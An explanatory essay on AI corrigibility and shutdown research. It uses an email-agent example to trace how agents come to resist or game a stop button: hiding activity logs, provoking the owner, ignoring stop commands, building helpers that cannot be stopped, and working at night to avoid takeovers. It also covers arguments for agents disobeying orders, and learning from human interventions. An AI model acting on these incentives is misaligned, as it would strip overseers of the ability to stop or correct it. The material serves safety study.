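A person can count on stopping an agent only if it stops even when it disagrees with her. Researchers call an agent *interruptible* if it neither resists being stopped or overridden nor tries to bring it about. Under the off-switch theorem, an agent has reason to accept a veto because it is uncertain about the person's goals. Critics of the theorem want the stop to work whatever the agent believes, even when it has become certain of something false.

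### When the agent has learned enough to stop asking

Researchers at MIRI argue that an agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's response to Russell's research group at Berkeley.

In the example of the landlord's thread, the email agent first put the probability that deleting the thread would harm its owner at 0.1, and asking her was worthwhile if her error rate $\varepsilon$ was below about 0.36. Suppose the agent then learns more about her, and the probability of harm falls to 0.01. The incentive to ask drops to $0.1 - 2.08\varepsilon$, as it did for the overconfident agent described earlier, so asking is worthwhile only if her error rate is below about 0.05. If she errs one time in ten, asking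 her is no longer worthwhile, even though her reliability hasn't changed. If the probability of harm falls to 0.001, she has to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

If the agent has learned correctly, it is right not to ask, because this owner's mistakes would do more damage than her vetoes prevent. But an agent that has learned something false does the same calculation and also stops asking. The owner most needs to be able to stop the agent in this second case.

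The problem can also arise before the agent has learned anything. If it expects to learn the person's goals by watching her and then serve them better than she could, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

Keeping the agent uncertain forever does not help. If the person's behaviour reveals her goals, the agent can learn from it and become less uncertain. If her behaviour reveals nothing about her goals, the agent has no reason to defer to her. If no evidence can settle the remaining uncertainty, the agent maximises the average over the goals it still considers possible, which is itself a fixed goal.

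*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example, in which an agent aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It therefore investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. When its horrified programmers try to switch it off, it resists, because their horror has no bearing on the question it is trying to answer. The agent is not *corrigible*, which Soares and colleagues define as tolerating or assisting correction.

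A corrigible agent would have to allow for the possibility that its whole method of learning from people is wrong. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, adds that the agent could not treat this possibility as one more uncertainty to average over. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody was close to expressing such an attitude mathematically.

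### When the agent starts from a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make an error in an agent that learns a person's goals. Carey's first game can be adapted to email. The agent can archive a thread, which is worth 1, or delete it, which is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 1 (the owner needs the thread) or 0 (she doesn't). Deleting a thread she needs loses her 50. The agent doesn't know $\theta$ and tries to infer it from the owner's instructions. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the agent values deletion at $2 + 52\theta$.

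The faulty agent values deletion at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it deletes the thread whatever she tells it. It is uncertain about her goals, as the off-switch theorem requires, but none of the possibilities it considers would make it archive the thread. In 5 per cent of cases the agent is faulty and she needs the thread, which reduces her expected payoff by 2.5. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, her expected payoff is −1.05.

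Giving her a stop instruction, worth 0, makes no difference, because 2 and 54 are also more than 0. The result changes if separate code halts the agent whenever she says stop. She can then ask the agent to archive every thread and halt it if it starts to delete one. A sound agent gives her 1 and a faulty one gives her 0, for an average of 0.9.

This works only if the agent can't bypass the code. In a further version, the agent can also reach the same result by a route that never passes through a state where she can stop it. The faulty agent takes that route because it knows she might say stop.

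Carey says that a wrong prior (wrong starting probabilities) can cause the same problems. For example, the email agent might start with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that its owner needs the landlord's thread and assume that she errs once in a hundred decisions. When she tells it to stop, the probability rises to only about 1 per cent. Deletion still has an expected value of about 1.88, so an agent free to ignore her would treat the instruction as a mistake and carry on. A second, independent instruction would raise the probability to about 50 per cent and change the agent's decision. An agent that started at zero would not change its decision however many times she told it to stop.

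### The case for an agent that sometimes disobeys

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse the game described earlier in which an agent can obey a person's orders or do something else. They measure what it gains by choosing for itself with what they call the autonomy advantage:

$$A = E[R(s, a) - R(s, o)].$$

$A$ is the expected extra reward from the agent's own choice $a$ instead of the person's order $o$. It is zero for an agent that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that $A$ is never negative for an agent that correctly infers the person's goals from her orders and then takes the action with the best expected value. Such an agent always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational.

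Suppose the owner tells the agent to keep eighteen of twenty similar threads and mistakenly tells it to delete the other two. An obedient agent deletes both, while one that has worked out what she wants keeps them. The less reliable she is, the more an agent can eventually gain by departing from her orders, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences from them.

But if the two threads were duplicates and the agent cannot represent duplicates, it overrules two sensible orders. In simulations, agents missing relevant features could do worse than a fully obedient agent, while agents with extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an agent too many features rather than too few.

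They also compare two ways of estimating her goals. Maximum likelihood picks the goals that make her orders most probable, without using the agent's prior beliefs. If the person is noisily rational, an agent using this method obeys her first order whenever any other agent that estimates her goals from her orders would, and misestimating her reliability does not change its actions. The theoretically optimal agent averages over all possible goals and has neither property. It can do worse than the maximum likelihood agent if its assumptions are wrong.

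The high rate of obedience to first orders also gives the agent a way to check its model. The agent obeys ten orders, then works out for each one whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check helped when the model was missing features and did no lasting harm when it wasn't.

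Carey points out that some errors pass the check. Suppose the email agent records both archiving and deleting as "remove", and always carries out "remove" by deleting. Its owner orders it to archive ten threads. The agent predicts "remove" correctly ten times, concludes that its model is sound, and then deletes everything she would have archived.

The conclusion of the obedience paper, which Russell co-authored, replies to the problem of fully updated deference. It argues that an agent with a perfect model should decide for itself when to obey, because it will serve the person better that way. Until agents have such a model, designers should make sure they err on the side of obedience. On this view, it isn't a problem that a fully informed agent stops deferring. Critics doubt that the agent will be correctly informed, and they want a stop that works even if the agent is misinformed and nobody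 has noticed.

### Whether uncertainty guarantees deference

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, criticises the off-switch result even for agents with error-free code. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable, because she refuses in the one case in ten where the booking would be bad for her. If her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so the assistant stops asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Her answer could mislead because the assistant misheard it, or because she was lying or deceiving herself.

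This also weakens Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison with free information, because an agent that defers cannot ignore a refusal. An agent can therefore be willing to listen to a person but unwilling to let her decide. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

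The original off-switch paper showed that unreliable people weaken the agent's incentive to defer. Neth adds that this undermines the design's main attraction, which was that designers would not have to write down the right goals, because the agent would defer to people who knew them. If deference depends on the agent's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

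Neth also doubts that agents will always value information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may do the same, and Benavoli and colleagues leave open the use of such ranges in AI systems. Exact Bayesian updating is too demanding for large problems, and an agent that expects to update badly may sometimes do better by not learning.

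An agent with these flaws might still defer almost every time. Neth replies that one failure could be enough if the result is permanent, citing Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky orange forever. This reply matters less for an email agent whose deleted messages can be recovered for thirty days.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Designers can try to remove the agent's interest in whether someone stops it, instead of relying on uncertainty. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses it, and should not try to prevent or cause a press. It should build other agents only if they also obey the button. When no one presses the button, the agent should do its normal job well.

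Their starting point is to give the agent one utility function for each case:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$U_N$ measures success at the normal task, and $U_S$ gives the agent a fixed amount $c$ for shutting down and less for anything else. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss to make a press of the shutdown button less likely if $c$ is too low, and more likely if $c$ is too high.

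Suppose finishing the inbox is worth 10 to the email agent, and there is a 50 per cent chance its owner will stop it first. It can hide its activity log, which reduces that chance to 10 per cent, or provoke her, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action reduces the value of finishing to 9.

| What the agent does | $c = 0$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 5 | 10 | 15 |
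| Hides its log | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provokes the owner | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent hides its log if $c$ is 0 and provokes her if $c$ is 20. It works normally if $c$ is 10, the same as the value of finishing. Setting $c$ this way is the idea behind *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. When someone stops the agent, it receives what it would have expected to earn otherwise.

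Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the condition that the agent should want to keep the switch working. Simple versions of the method don't meet this condition, because an agent that gains nothing from being stoppable has no reason to look after the switch. In Carey's example, the agent leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would reduce its utility even slightly, but uses the switch's parts for something else if that would gain it slightly more. The email agent might erase its activity log to free up storage. It might also write a helper program that ignores stop commands, because it has no reason to make its helpers stoppable.

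Another problem is that an agent made exactly indifferent at every moment has no basis for choosing between stopping and continuing, since both always have the same value. It could let the person break the tie, but it would then have to consult her whenever stopping was possible, and she would gain little from having an agent. Designers also need to define a safe shutdown, because an agent that halts halfway through moving an archive may do more damage than one that finishes. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, and they found no method that met all five of their requirements.

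### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Another approach concerns what an agent learns from repeated interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or, for a larger reward, go outside to carry boxes in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it may learn to stay in and sort boxes, even though nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

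Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\lambda I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \lambda I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

$I(s)$ is the probability of a call to interrupt, $\lambda$ is the probability that the system acts on the call, $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ is the policy it then imposes, and $\pi$ is the agent's own policy. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy comes to perform as well as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions, even though the agent is interrupted while it learns.

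Their proof uses a small task, restated here for email. The agent can stay with newsletters and earn 0.9 per step, or alternate between newsletters and correspondence and earn 1 per step. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, alternating is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. Suppose the owner interrupts the agent at least half the time when it reaches her correspondence, and it earns nothing on the interrupted steps. Alternating is then worth less than 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task stays with the newsletters, where she never interrupts it.

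Whether an agent makes this mistake depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action in each state. After taking an action that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, each algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

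Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action in $s'$, whatever happens there. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action that actually follows. If the owner takes over as soon as the email agent opens her correspondence, only Sarsa counts the forced action against opening it. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, while ordinary Sarsa is not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

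The guarantee has several conditions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out traps such as permanent deletion. It also has to keep exploring, so the system must sometimes ignore a call to interrupt. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets the probability of acting on a call to $\lambda = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, which is 90 per cent on the hundredth visit and 99 per cent on the ten-thousandth. This is a serious drawback in a stop button, particularly early in training, when the agent is most likely to need stopping.

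Because the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, it doesn't prepare for interruptions. If the owner takes over at five o'clock every day, the agent may still start reorganising her archive five minutes before. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes Q-learning's behaviour as a form of ignorance. An agent that ignores the possibility of being stopped has no reason to disable the stop button or to repair it.

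### Giving shutdown a separate priority

More recently, researchers have looked for preferences that would make even a capable planner accept being stopped. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems that show how hard this is. They suggest that an agent whose preferences meet a few ordinary-looking conditions will often interfere with its shutdown button, either to keep people from pressing it or to make them press it, even when it has to give something up to do so.

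Adding a shutdown option to an ordinary reward function is not enough. In a model from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), shutting down earns the agent 0 forever, but states that people consider catastrophic still earn it some reward, so it prefers a catastrophe to shutting down. The agent can also rewire itself to receive more than twice the normal maximum reward, which it prefers even more if it gives enough weight to the future.

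A large penalty for ignoring a stop command has a similar weakness. If the penalty is 1,000, an agent that values finishing its task at 1,001 will ignore the command. Benavoli and colleagues argue that shutdown requires *lexicographic* utilities, under which the agent first compares its options by how well they respect shutdown and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then outweigh obeying a stop command. The results about deference and uncertainty still apply to the task.

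Strict priority can make an agent useless if the priority covers every small change in the chance of a successful shutdown. The email agent might spend all day testing its stop button, because each test makes a failure slightly less likely and that outweighs any amount of filing. Designers can avoid this by limiting the top priority to how the agent responds to a command it has received, but the agent then has no strong reason to make sure that commands reach it.

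In 2025, researchers developed a different approach that limits which courses of events the agent has preferences between. Designers train it to prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It then has no preference between being stopped at noon and running until evening. Under some further conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time.

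Suppose the email agent's work is worth 4 if its owner stops it at noon and 10 if it runs until evening. Hiding its log reduces both values by 1 but lowers the chance of a stop at noon from 50 to 10 per cent. An ordinary agent hides the log, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 is more than the 7 it expects otherwise. An agent that ignores the probabilities compares 3 with 4 and 9 with 10, and leaves the log alone because hiding it makes the work less valuable in both cases. If erasing the log freed storage and made the work slightly more valuable in both cases, the agent would erase it, much as in Carey's objection to utility indifference.

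*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would shut itself down and harm nobody. But an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button might manipulate people into pressing it, like the email agent that provokes its owner when $c$ is 20. The paper argues that this problem is not very serious, but how serious it is depends on what the agent could do to alarm people before they stopped it.

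These proposals mostly concern agents with explicit utility functions, which today's language models do not have. Tests of whether current models accept being stopped have given mixed results.

### When an interruption is also evidence

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from affecting what the agent learns, but an agent that infers goals needs to learn from them. Orseau and Armstrong could exclude interruptions from learning because they assumed that the designers had already given the agent the right reward function. An interruption because of rain is not evidence about whether people want the boxes. In the inbox, the owner's takeover may be the only sign that the agent's goals are wrong. An agent that disregards it will try to delete the insurer's thread next.

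The obvious way to make an agent learn from takeovers is to penalise it for each one, as the robot-learning method RLIF does. The agent can then reduce the penalty by behaving better or by making a person less likely to step in when it behaves badly. Suppose it makes ten bad deletions a week and its owner catches 80 per cent of them, so there are eight takeovers. Halving its mistakes would reduce that to four. If it still made ten but worked at night, when she catches only 20 per cent, there would be two takeovers. The penalty therefore favours working at night, although eight bad deletions would go unnoticed instead of two.

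A further penalty for avoiding the owner might not help. Soares and colleagues argue that such penalties give a capable agent a reason to search for ways of avoiding the owner that the penalty does not cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. In 2018, William Saunders and colleagues reported a similar problem in practice, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a program meant to block its dangerous actions.

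Stopping an agent can create this incentive even without a penalty, because the agent loses the reward it would have earned. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a "child" agent that can switch off the "mother" who supervises it. In the versions where she stopped the agent, it frequently switched her off in all five runs, but it almost never did so in the versions where she corrected it. The agent would leave her on only if its reward for caring behaviour was at least about 0.82 times what it could earn for itself. The simulation is very simple, but it suggests that an agent may have less reason to resist a correction that lets it carry on than to resist being stopped.

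Designers can separate learning the owner's goals from the incentive to avoid takeovers. The agent keeps an estimate $\hat{R}$ of the owner's reward function and updates it from her actions while she is in control. It then plans to maximise $\hat{R}$ with no penalty for takeovers, and learns the value of its actions as Q-learning does, as if it would always choose the next action itself. After she rescues the landlord's thread, the agent values keeping such threads more and leaves the insurer's thread alone. It does not learn that working at night is better, because a takeover itself carries no reward or penalty.

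Carey recommends making the stop separate too, with a small module that watches for stop commands and overrides everything else. Programmers could check this module thoroughly, even if they could not check the rest of the agent. An error in $\hat{R}$ would then affect what the agent does between stops, but not whether it stops. The agent would still need a reason not to remove or bypass the module, which is the problem utility indifference and the later proposals try to solve.

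This separation works well for an agent that only learns which actions have worked before. It is less reliable for one that can predict how a takeover will change $\hat{R}$. If the email agent thinks deleting old threads is good, it can foresee that a takeover may lead it to keep them, which is a loss under its current estimate. It then has a reason to prevent the takeover even though no penalty applies. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses this problem for agents that update their own values. Designers could compensate the agent for every change to its goals, but that would bring back the difficulties of utility indifference.

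## What a takeover shows about a person's goals

An agent that revises its estimate of a person's goals after each takeover has to decide how much to change it. When the owner of the email agent takes over at the landlord's thread, the agent can learn from the fact that she stepped in, from what she then does, and from the earlier deletions she let pass. Several robot-learning methods rely on one or more of these sources. Two studies of how people actually behave help check these methods' assumptions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising robots, and *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising agents that use websites.

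### Updating on takeovers and silence

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a thread matters to its owner, and it starts to delete the thread while she watches. If the thread matters, she takes over with a probability of 0.7, since she may miss it or decide that stopping the agent isn't worth the trouble. If it doesn't matter, she still takes over with a probability of 0.05, perhaps because she misreads the subject line. After a takeover, the probability that the thread matters is

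$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.61.$$

If she does nothing, it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.03.$$

A takeover is strong evidence that the thread matters, because it is 14 times as likely if the thread matters as if it doesn't. Silence is weaker evidence that the thread doesn't matter, because it is only about three times as likely if the thread doesn't matter as if it does.

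Now suppose she watches only half the time, and the agent can't tell when. The chance of a takeover halves in both cases, to 0.35 and 0.025. One is still 14 times the other, so a takeover still raises the probability to 0.61. But silence may now mean that she was out of the room, and it lowers the probability only to about 0.07. If she watches with probability $w$, silence multiplies the odds that the thread matters by

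$$\frac{1 - 0.7w}{1 - 0.05w},$$

which is 1 when $w$ is zero, so silence then carries no information.

An agent that wrongly believes a person is watching can become very confident that its actions are fine because she doesn't intervene. Suppose it deletes three similar threads while she sleeps, and assumes that either all of them matter or none do. Its probability that they matter falls from 10 per cent to about 0.35 per cent. If she takes over at a fourth thread in the morning, the probability rises only to about 5 per cent, and the agent may dismiss her takeover as a mistake.

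What she does after a takeover can strengthen or cancel the evidence it gave. Suppose that after taking over she keeps 95 per cent of threads that matter and 20 per cent of those that don't, and deletes the rest. If she keeps this thread, the probability that it matters rises from 0.61 to 0.88. If she deletes it herself, perhaps because she only wanted to save an attachment first, the probability drops to 0.09, slightly below its value before the takeover.

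### Silence as approval

In 2020, Jonathan Spencer and colleagues built a method called Expert Intervention Learning on the assumption that a person lets a robot continue while it is doing well enough and takes over when it is not. The robot learns a score for each action in each situation. Actions the person allowed must score above a threshold, and actions just before a takeover must score below it. While the person is in control, the action they choose must score higher than any alternative. Training adjusts any score that breaks one of these rules. In driving tasks, the method learned to avoid collisions using about a minute of human control.

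Treating the robot's behaviour as acceptable whenever nobody intervenes gives it far more data than the takeovers do, because most of the time nobody intervenes. It also makes the method depend on the supervisor paying attention. If she looks at her phone while a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, the method records the drift as acceptable.

### Penalties and rewards for taking over

In RLIF, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent receives a reward of −1 at the step where the person takes over and 0 at every other step, and learns from these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. The assumption is that the person is more likely to step in when the agent is acting badly. She doesn't have to perform the task well herself. Luo and colleagues found that RLIF outperformed imitation methods such as DAgger, especially when the supervisor's own actions were poor.

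The penalty also reaches earlier actions through the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action five steps before the takeover loses about 0.59. This helps if the mistake came early, but it also penalizes harmless steps in between. As in the earlier inbox example, an agent that plans ahead could reduce such penalties by avoiding its supervisor.

A takeover can also begin before the person is ready to help. *ROVE* (2026) describes people controlling a humanoid robot through a headset and motion capture. Even skilled operators often hesitated at first, pulled the robot's hand back or needed time to match its posture. The system therefore applies its penalty when the operator starts to make steady progress, so it treats the earlier fumbling as part of the failure rather than the recovery.

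Rewarding human control creates the opposite problem. When Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, gave the agent +1 for every step under human control, it learned to misbehave so that the person would take over. They instead train the agent's value estimate directly, towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the agent's action that the person overrode. The agent estimates values for other situations from the values of the situations they lead to. It gains nothing from the takeover itself, since the labels apply only to the choice between the two actions.

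### Learning only what differs

An agent that already does most of a task well doesn't need to learn the person's goals from scratch. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, assume that the person's reward function is the agent's existing one plus a difference:

$$r_{\text{person}} = r + \theta_R \cdot f_R.$$

Here $f_R$ is a list of features on which the agent and the person may disagree, and $\theta_R$ gives the weight of each. In a highway simulation, the agent's reward covered speed and collisions, but the person also wanted the car to stay in the right-hand lane.

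After each round of takeovers, the method compares the features of the person's driving with those that the agent's current policy would produce:

$$\theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R + \eta\,(f_{\text{person}} - f_{\text{agent}}).$$

If the car spends more time in the right-hand lane when she drives, the weight on that lane goes up, with step size $\eta$. The agent then improves its policy for the combined reward and repeats the comparison. It doesn't need to know $r$, because the existing policy shows which actions $r$ favours.

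In three trials of the highway task, a human supervisor had to take control for an average of 654 steps before takeovers occupied less than 5 per cent of the time. A method that inferred the whole reward function required 1,270 steps, even though it started from the same policy. When a robot arm pushed a wine bottle, the two methods required 423 and 564 steps, respectively.

Chen and colleagues told the supervisors which preference to enforce, and the list of features already contained it. The trials therefore show how quickly the method can learn the strength of a known kind of preference, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The method also assumes that the agent already performs well according to its own reward function. If the car drifts left because it steers badly, a takeover can look like evidence that the person prefers the right.

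The method can also use the periods when the supervisor does not take over. It treats the first part of each stretch of agent control as good enough and leaves out the last part before a takeover. In a simulated bottle task, this reduced the expert control needed to reach the 5 per cent threshold from about 3,340 steps to 2,340. It brought no such reduction on the simulated highway. The supervisor in both simulations was a program that monitored the agent constantly, so the lack of a takeover was more reliable evidence of good enough behaviour than it would be with a person.

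### Modelling the decision to step in

The model in MILE, by Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık (2025), covers both takeovers and silence. According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, it takes account of what the person would do herself and of what she expects the robot to do. In outline, the chance of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi(x),$$

where $x$ measures how much better her own action seems to her, allowing for her reluctance to step in. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. She takes over 16 per cent of the time if $x$ is −1, half the time if it is 0, and 84 per cent of the time if it is 1. The agent adjusts its policy so that the takeovers and silences it has seen become more probable under the model. Korkmaz and Bıyık report that a handful of interventions can be enough to learn a policy this way.

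The model includes the person's expectations, so it allows for someone who steps in because she wrongly thinks the robot is about to fail, whereas RLIF would penalise the robot for that takeover as for any other. But the agent observes only whether she stepped in and what she did. If it is wrong about her expectations, it will draw the wrong conclusion about her goals.

### Extending a correction into the future

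A driver who steers away from a barrier would presumably also want to steer away a moment later, when the barrier is closer. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use this idea to get more from each takeover. The agent forecasts its path for the next second and shows it to the supervisor. If she replaces the agent's action $a_n$ with her own action $a_h$, the method assumes that she would prefer $a_h$ to $a_n$ in each of the next $L$ forecast situations as well. For each such situation $\tilde{s}$, training reduces

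$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s})\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ here sets how strongly the preference counts. The expression gets smaller as the policy $\pi$ makes her action more likely and the rejected one less likely. The agent also imitates her actions in the situations where she took them.

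Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator with a human supervisor and 10,000 steps of training:

| Method | Success without help afterwards | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 76% | 2,900 |
| Proxy value propagation | 46% | 4,900 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45% | 3,200 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1% | 6,900 |

Expert Intervention Learning did far worse than Spencer and colleagues' own tests would suggest. The simulator had heavy traffic, and the designers of the winning method ran the comparison, so the task and the settings they used may explain part of the gap.

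The assumption holds only for a short time. In tests with a simulated supervisor, success was highest when each correction covered four forecast steps, or 0.4 seconds, and fell when the period was much longer. A sharp turn that avoids a barrier could put the car in a ditch two seconds later. In an inbox, the next item may have nothing to do with the last, so an email agent would do better to extend a correction to similar threads than to the next ones in the queue.

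### How many corrections it takes

Even if the agent interprets every correction properly, it may need a great many. In 2017, Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh studied this problem as *repeated inverse reinforcement learning*. An agent carries out a series of tasks for one person. It knows each task's own reward, but not the person's preferences that apply to every task, which the model represents with $d$ numbers. Whenever the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible by more than $\varepsilon$, the person shows it what she would have done.

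Each correction rules out some of the preferences the agent still considers possible. The agent acts on a set of preferences near the middle of those that remain, so each correction removes a large share of them. If an adversary chooses the tasks, the agent receives at most about $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ corrections. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. With ten preferences ($d = 10$) and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two limits are about 690 and 46 corrections, ignoring constants. With a hundred preferences, they are about 92,000 and 460.

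An agent can learn a person's preferences from far fewer tasks if it designs the tasks itself, because one task can test many preferences at once. An email agent, for example, could make up an inbox and ask its owner to sort it, but this would give the owner extra work.

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Adding the same amount to the reward for every state changes no decision, so the agent does not need to learn about it. A lack of variety in the tasks is more serious. If every thread about money in the owner's inbox comes from a company, the agent cannot tell from her corrections whether she cares about money or about companies. It can stop making mistakes while still relying on the wrong explanation, and the error will show up when a friend writes to her about a loan.

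These limits also assume that the person corrects every serious shortfall and always demonstrates the best behaviour. Both assumptions are doubtful for real supervisors.

### How people supervised a robot

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people familiar with remote control of robots to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps of data, including some 40,000 under human control. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task until it performed well, along with an estimate of how close any situation was to success.

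The robot's progress tended to stall or reverse before a person took over. Its actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. The researchers turned this pattern into a rule that predicts a takeover when the estimated value has fallen by more than a set amount over the last nine steps.

The progress rule caught 61 per cent of takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the current action. However, only 18 per cent of its alarms coincided with a takeover, against 11 per cent for the other rule, so most of what determines when a particular person steps in is still unexplained. The participants' instructions may also have influenced the finding. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that people took over when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, but do not say whether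 the participants had been told to do so.

The corrections were often poor. After a person's action during a takeover, the robot was on average 3.16 times as far from finishing as it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times in ordinary demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

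If a person's action is better 60 per cent of the time, one correction should raise the belief that it is better from 50 per cent to only 60. Five independent corrections in the same direction would raise it to 88 per cent. Five from the least accurate participant would raise it to only about 60 per cent, and five from the most accurate to nearly 99. A method that copies every correction as expert advice is too confident in all these cases.

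These percentages depend on a learned estimate of value, which can be wrong about unusual strategies. Some participants reached for an object from the left when the robot had learned to approach it from the right. Either approach can work, but an estimate trained on one may assign too low a value to the first few movements of the other, so the true share of helpful corrections could be higher.

### Learning from imperfect corrections

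Q-OIL, the algorithm that the researchers designed in response, treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. It learns two estimates of how much reward each action will lead to, which reinforcement learning researchers call *critics*. The task critic uses only the reward $r$ for completing the task. The optimistic critic adds a bonus $b$ to any action that the person took while in control. Their targets are

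$$\text{task: } r + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s', a') \qquad \text{optimistic: } r + b + \gamma Q_{\text{task}}(s', a').$$

The policy favours actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and slightly imitates the person's corrections. Both critics use the *task* critic to value what happens next, so the bonus applies only to the person's own action.

A single critic would credit the bonus to whatever the robot did before the takeover. With Q-OIL's settings of $b$ = 0.025 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, an action immediately before a 20-step takeover would gain about 0.45 in value, nearly half the reward for completing the task. The robot would then have a reason to get stuck, which is what Peng and colleagues saw when they rewarded human control. With two critics, the bonus doesn't raise the value of that action, except to the extent that neural networks give similar values to similar actions.

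As the robot improves, takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of its training data, so the bonus loses influence. The robot can then settle on its own way of doing the task, even if the person would have done it differently.

In a further test, four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time allowed. On three tasks with a real robot arm, where one person supervised all the training, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. After training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts, while a robot trained with a similar method that lacked the bonus never succeeded. For pouring coffee beans from a test tube,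 the success rates were 70 per cent with Q-OIL and 30 per cent with the other method, but each figure comes from only ten attempts.

*ROVE*, which trained a humanoid robot to wipe a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster, supports the warning about copying. When the robot learned to imitate the operators' takeovers with HG-DAgger, it did worse at both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly. ROVE learns how well the task can go from each situation by giving more weight to the best recoveries in its data than to the average ones. Over three rounds of training, its success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 57 to 87 per cent on the toaster task.

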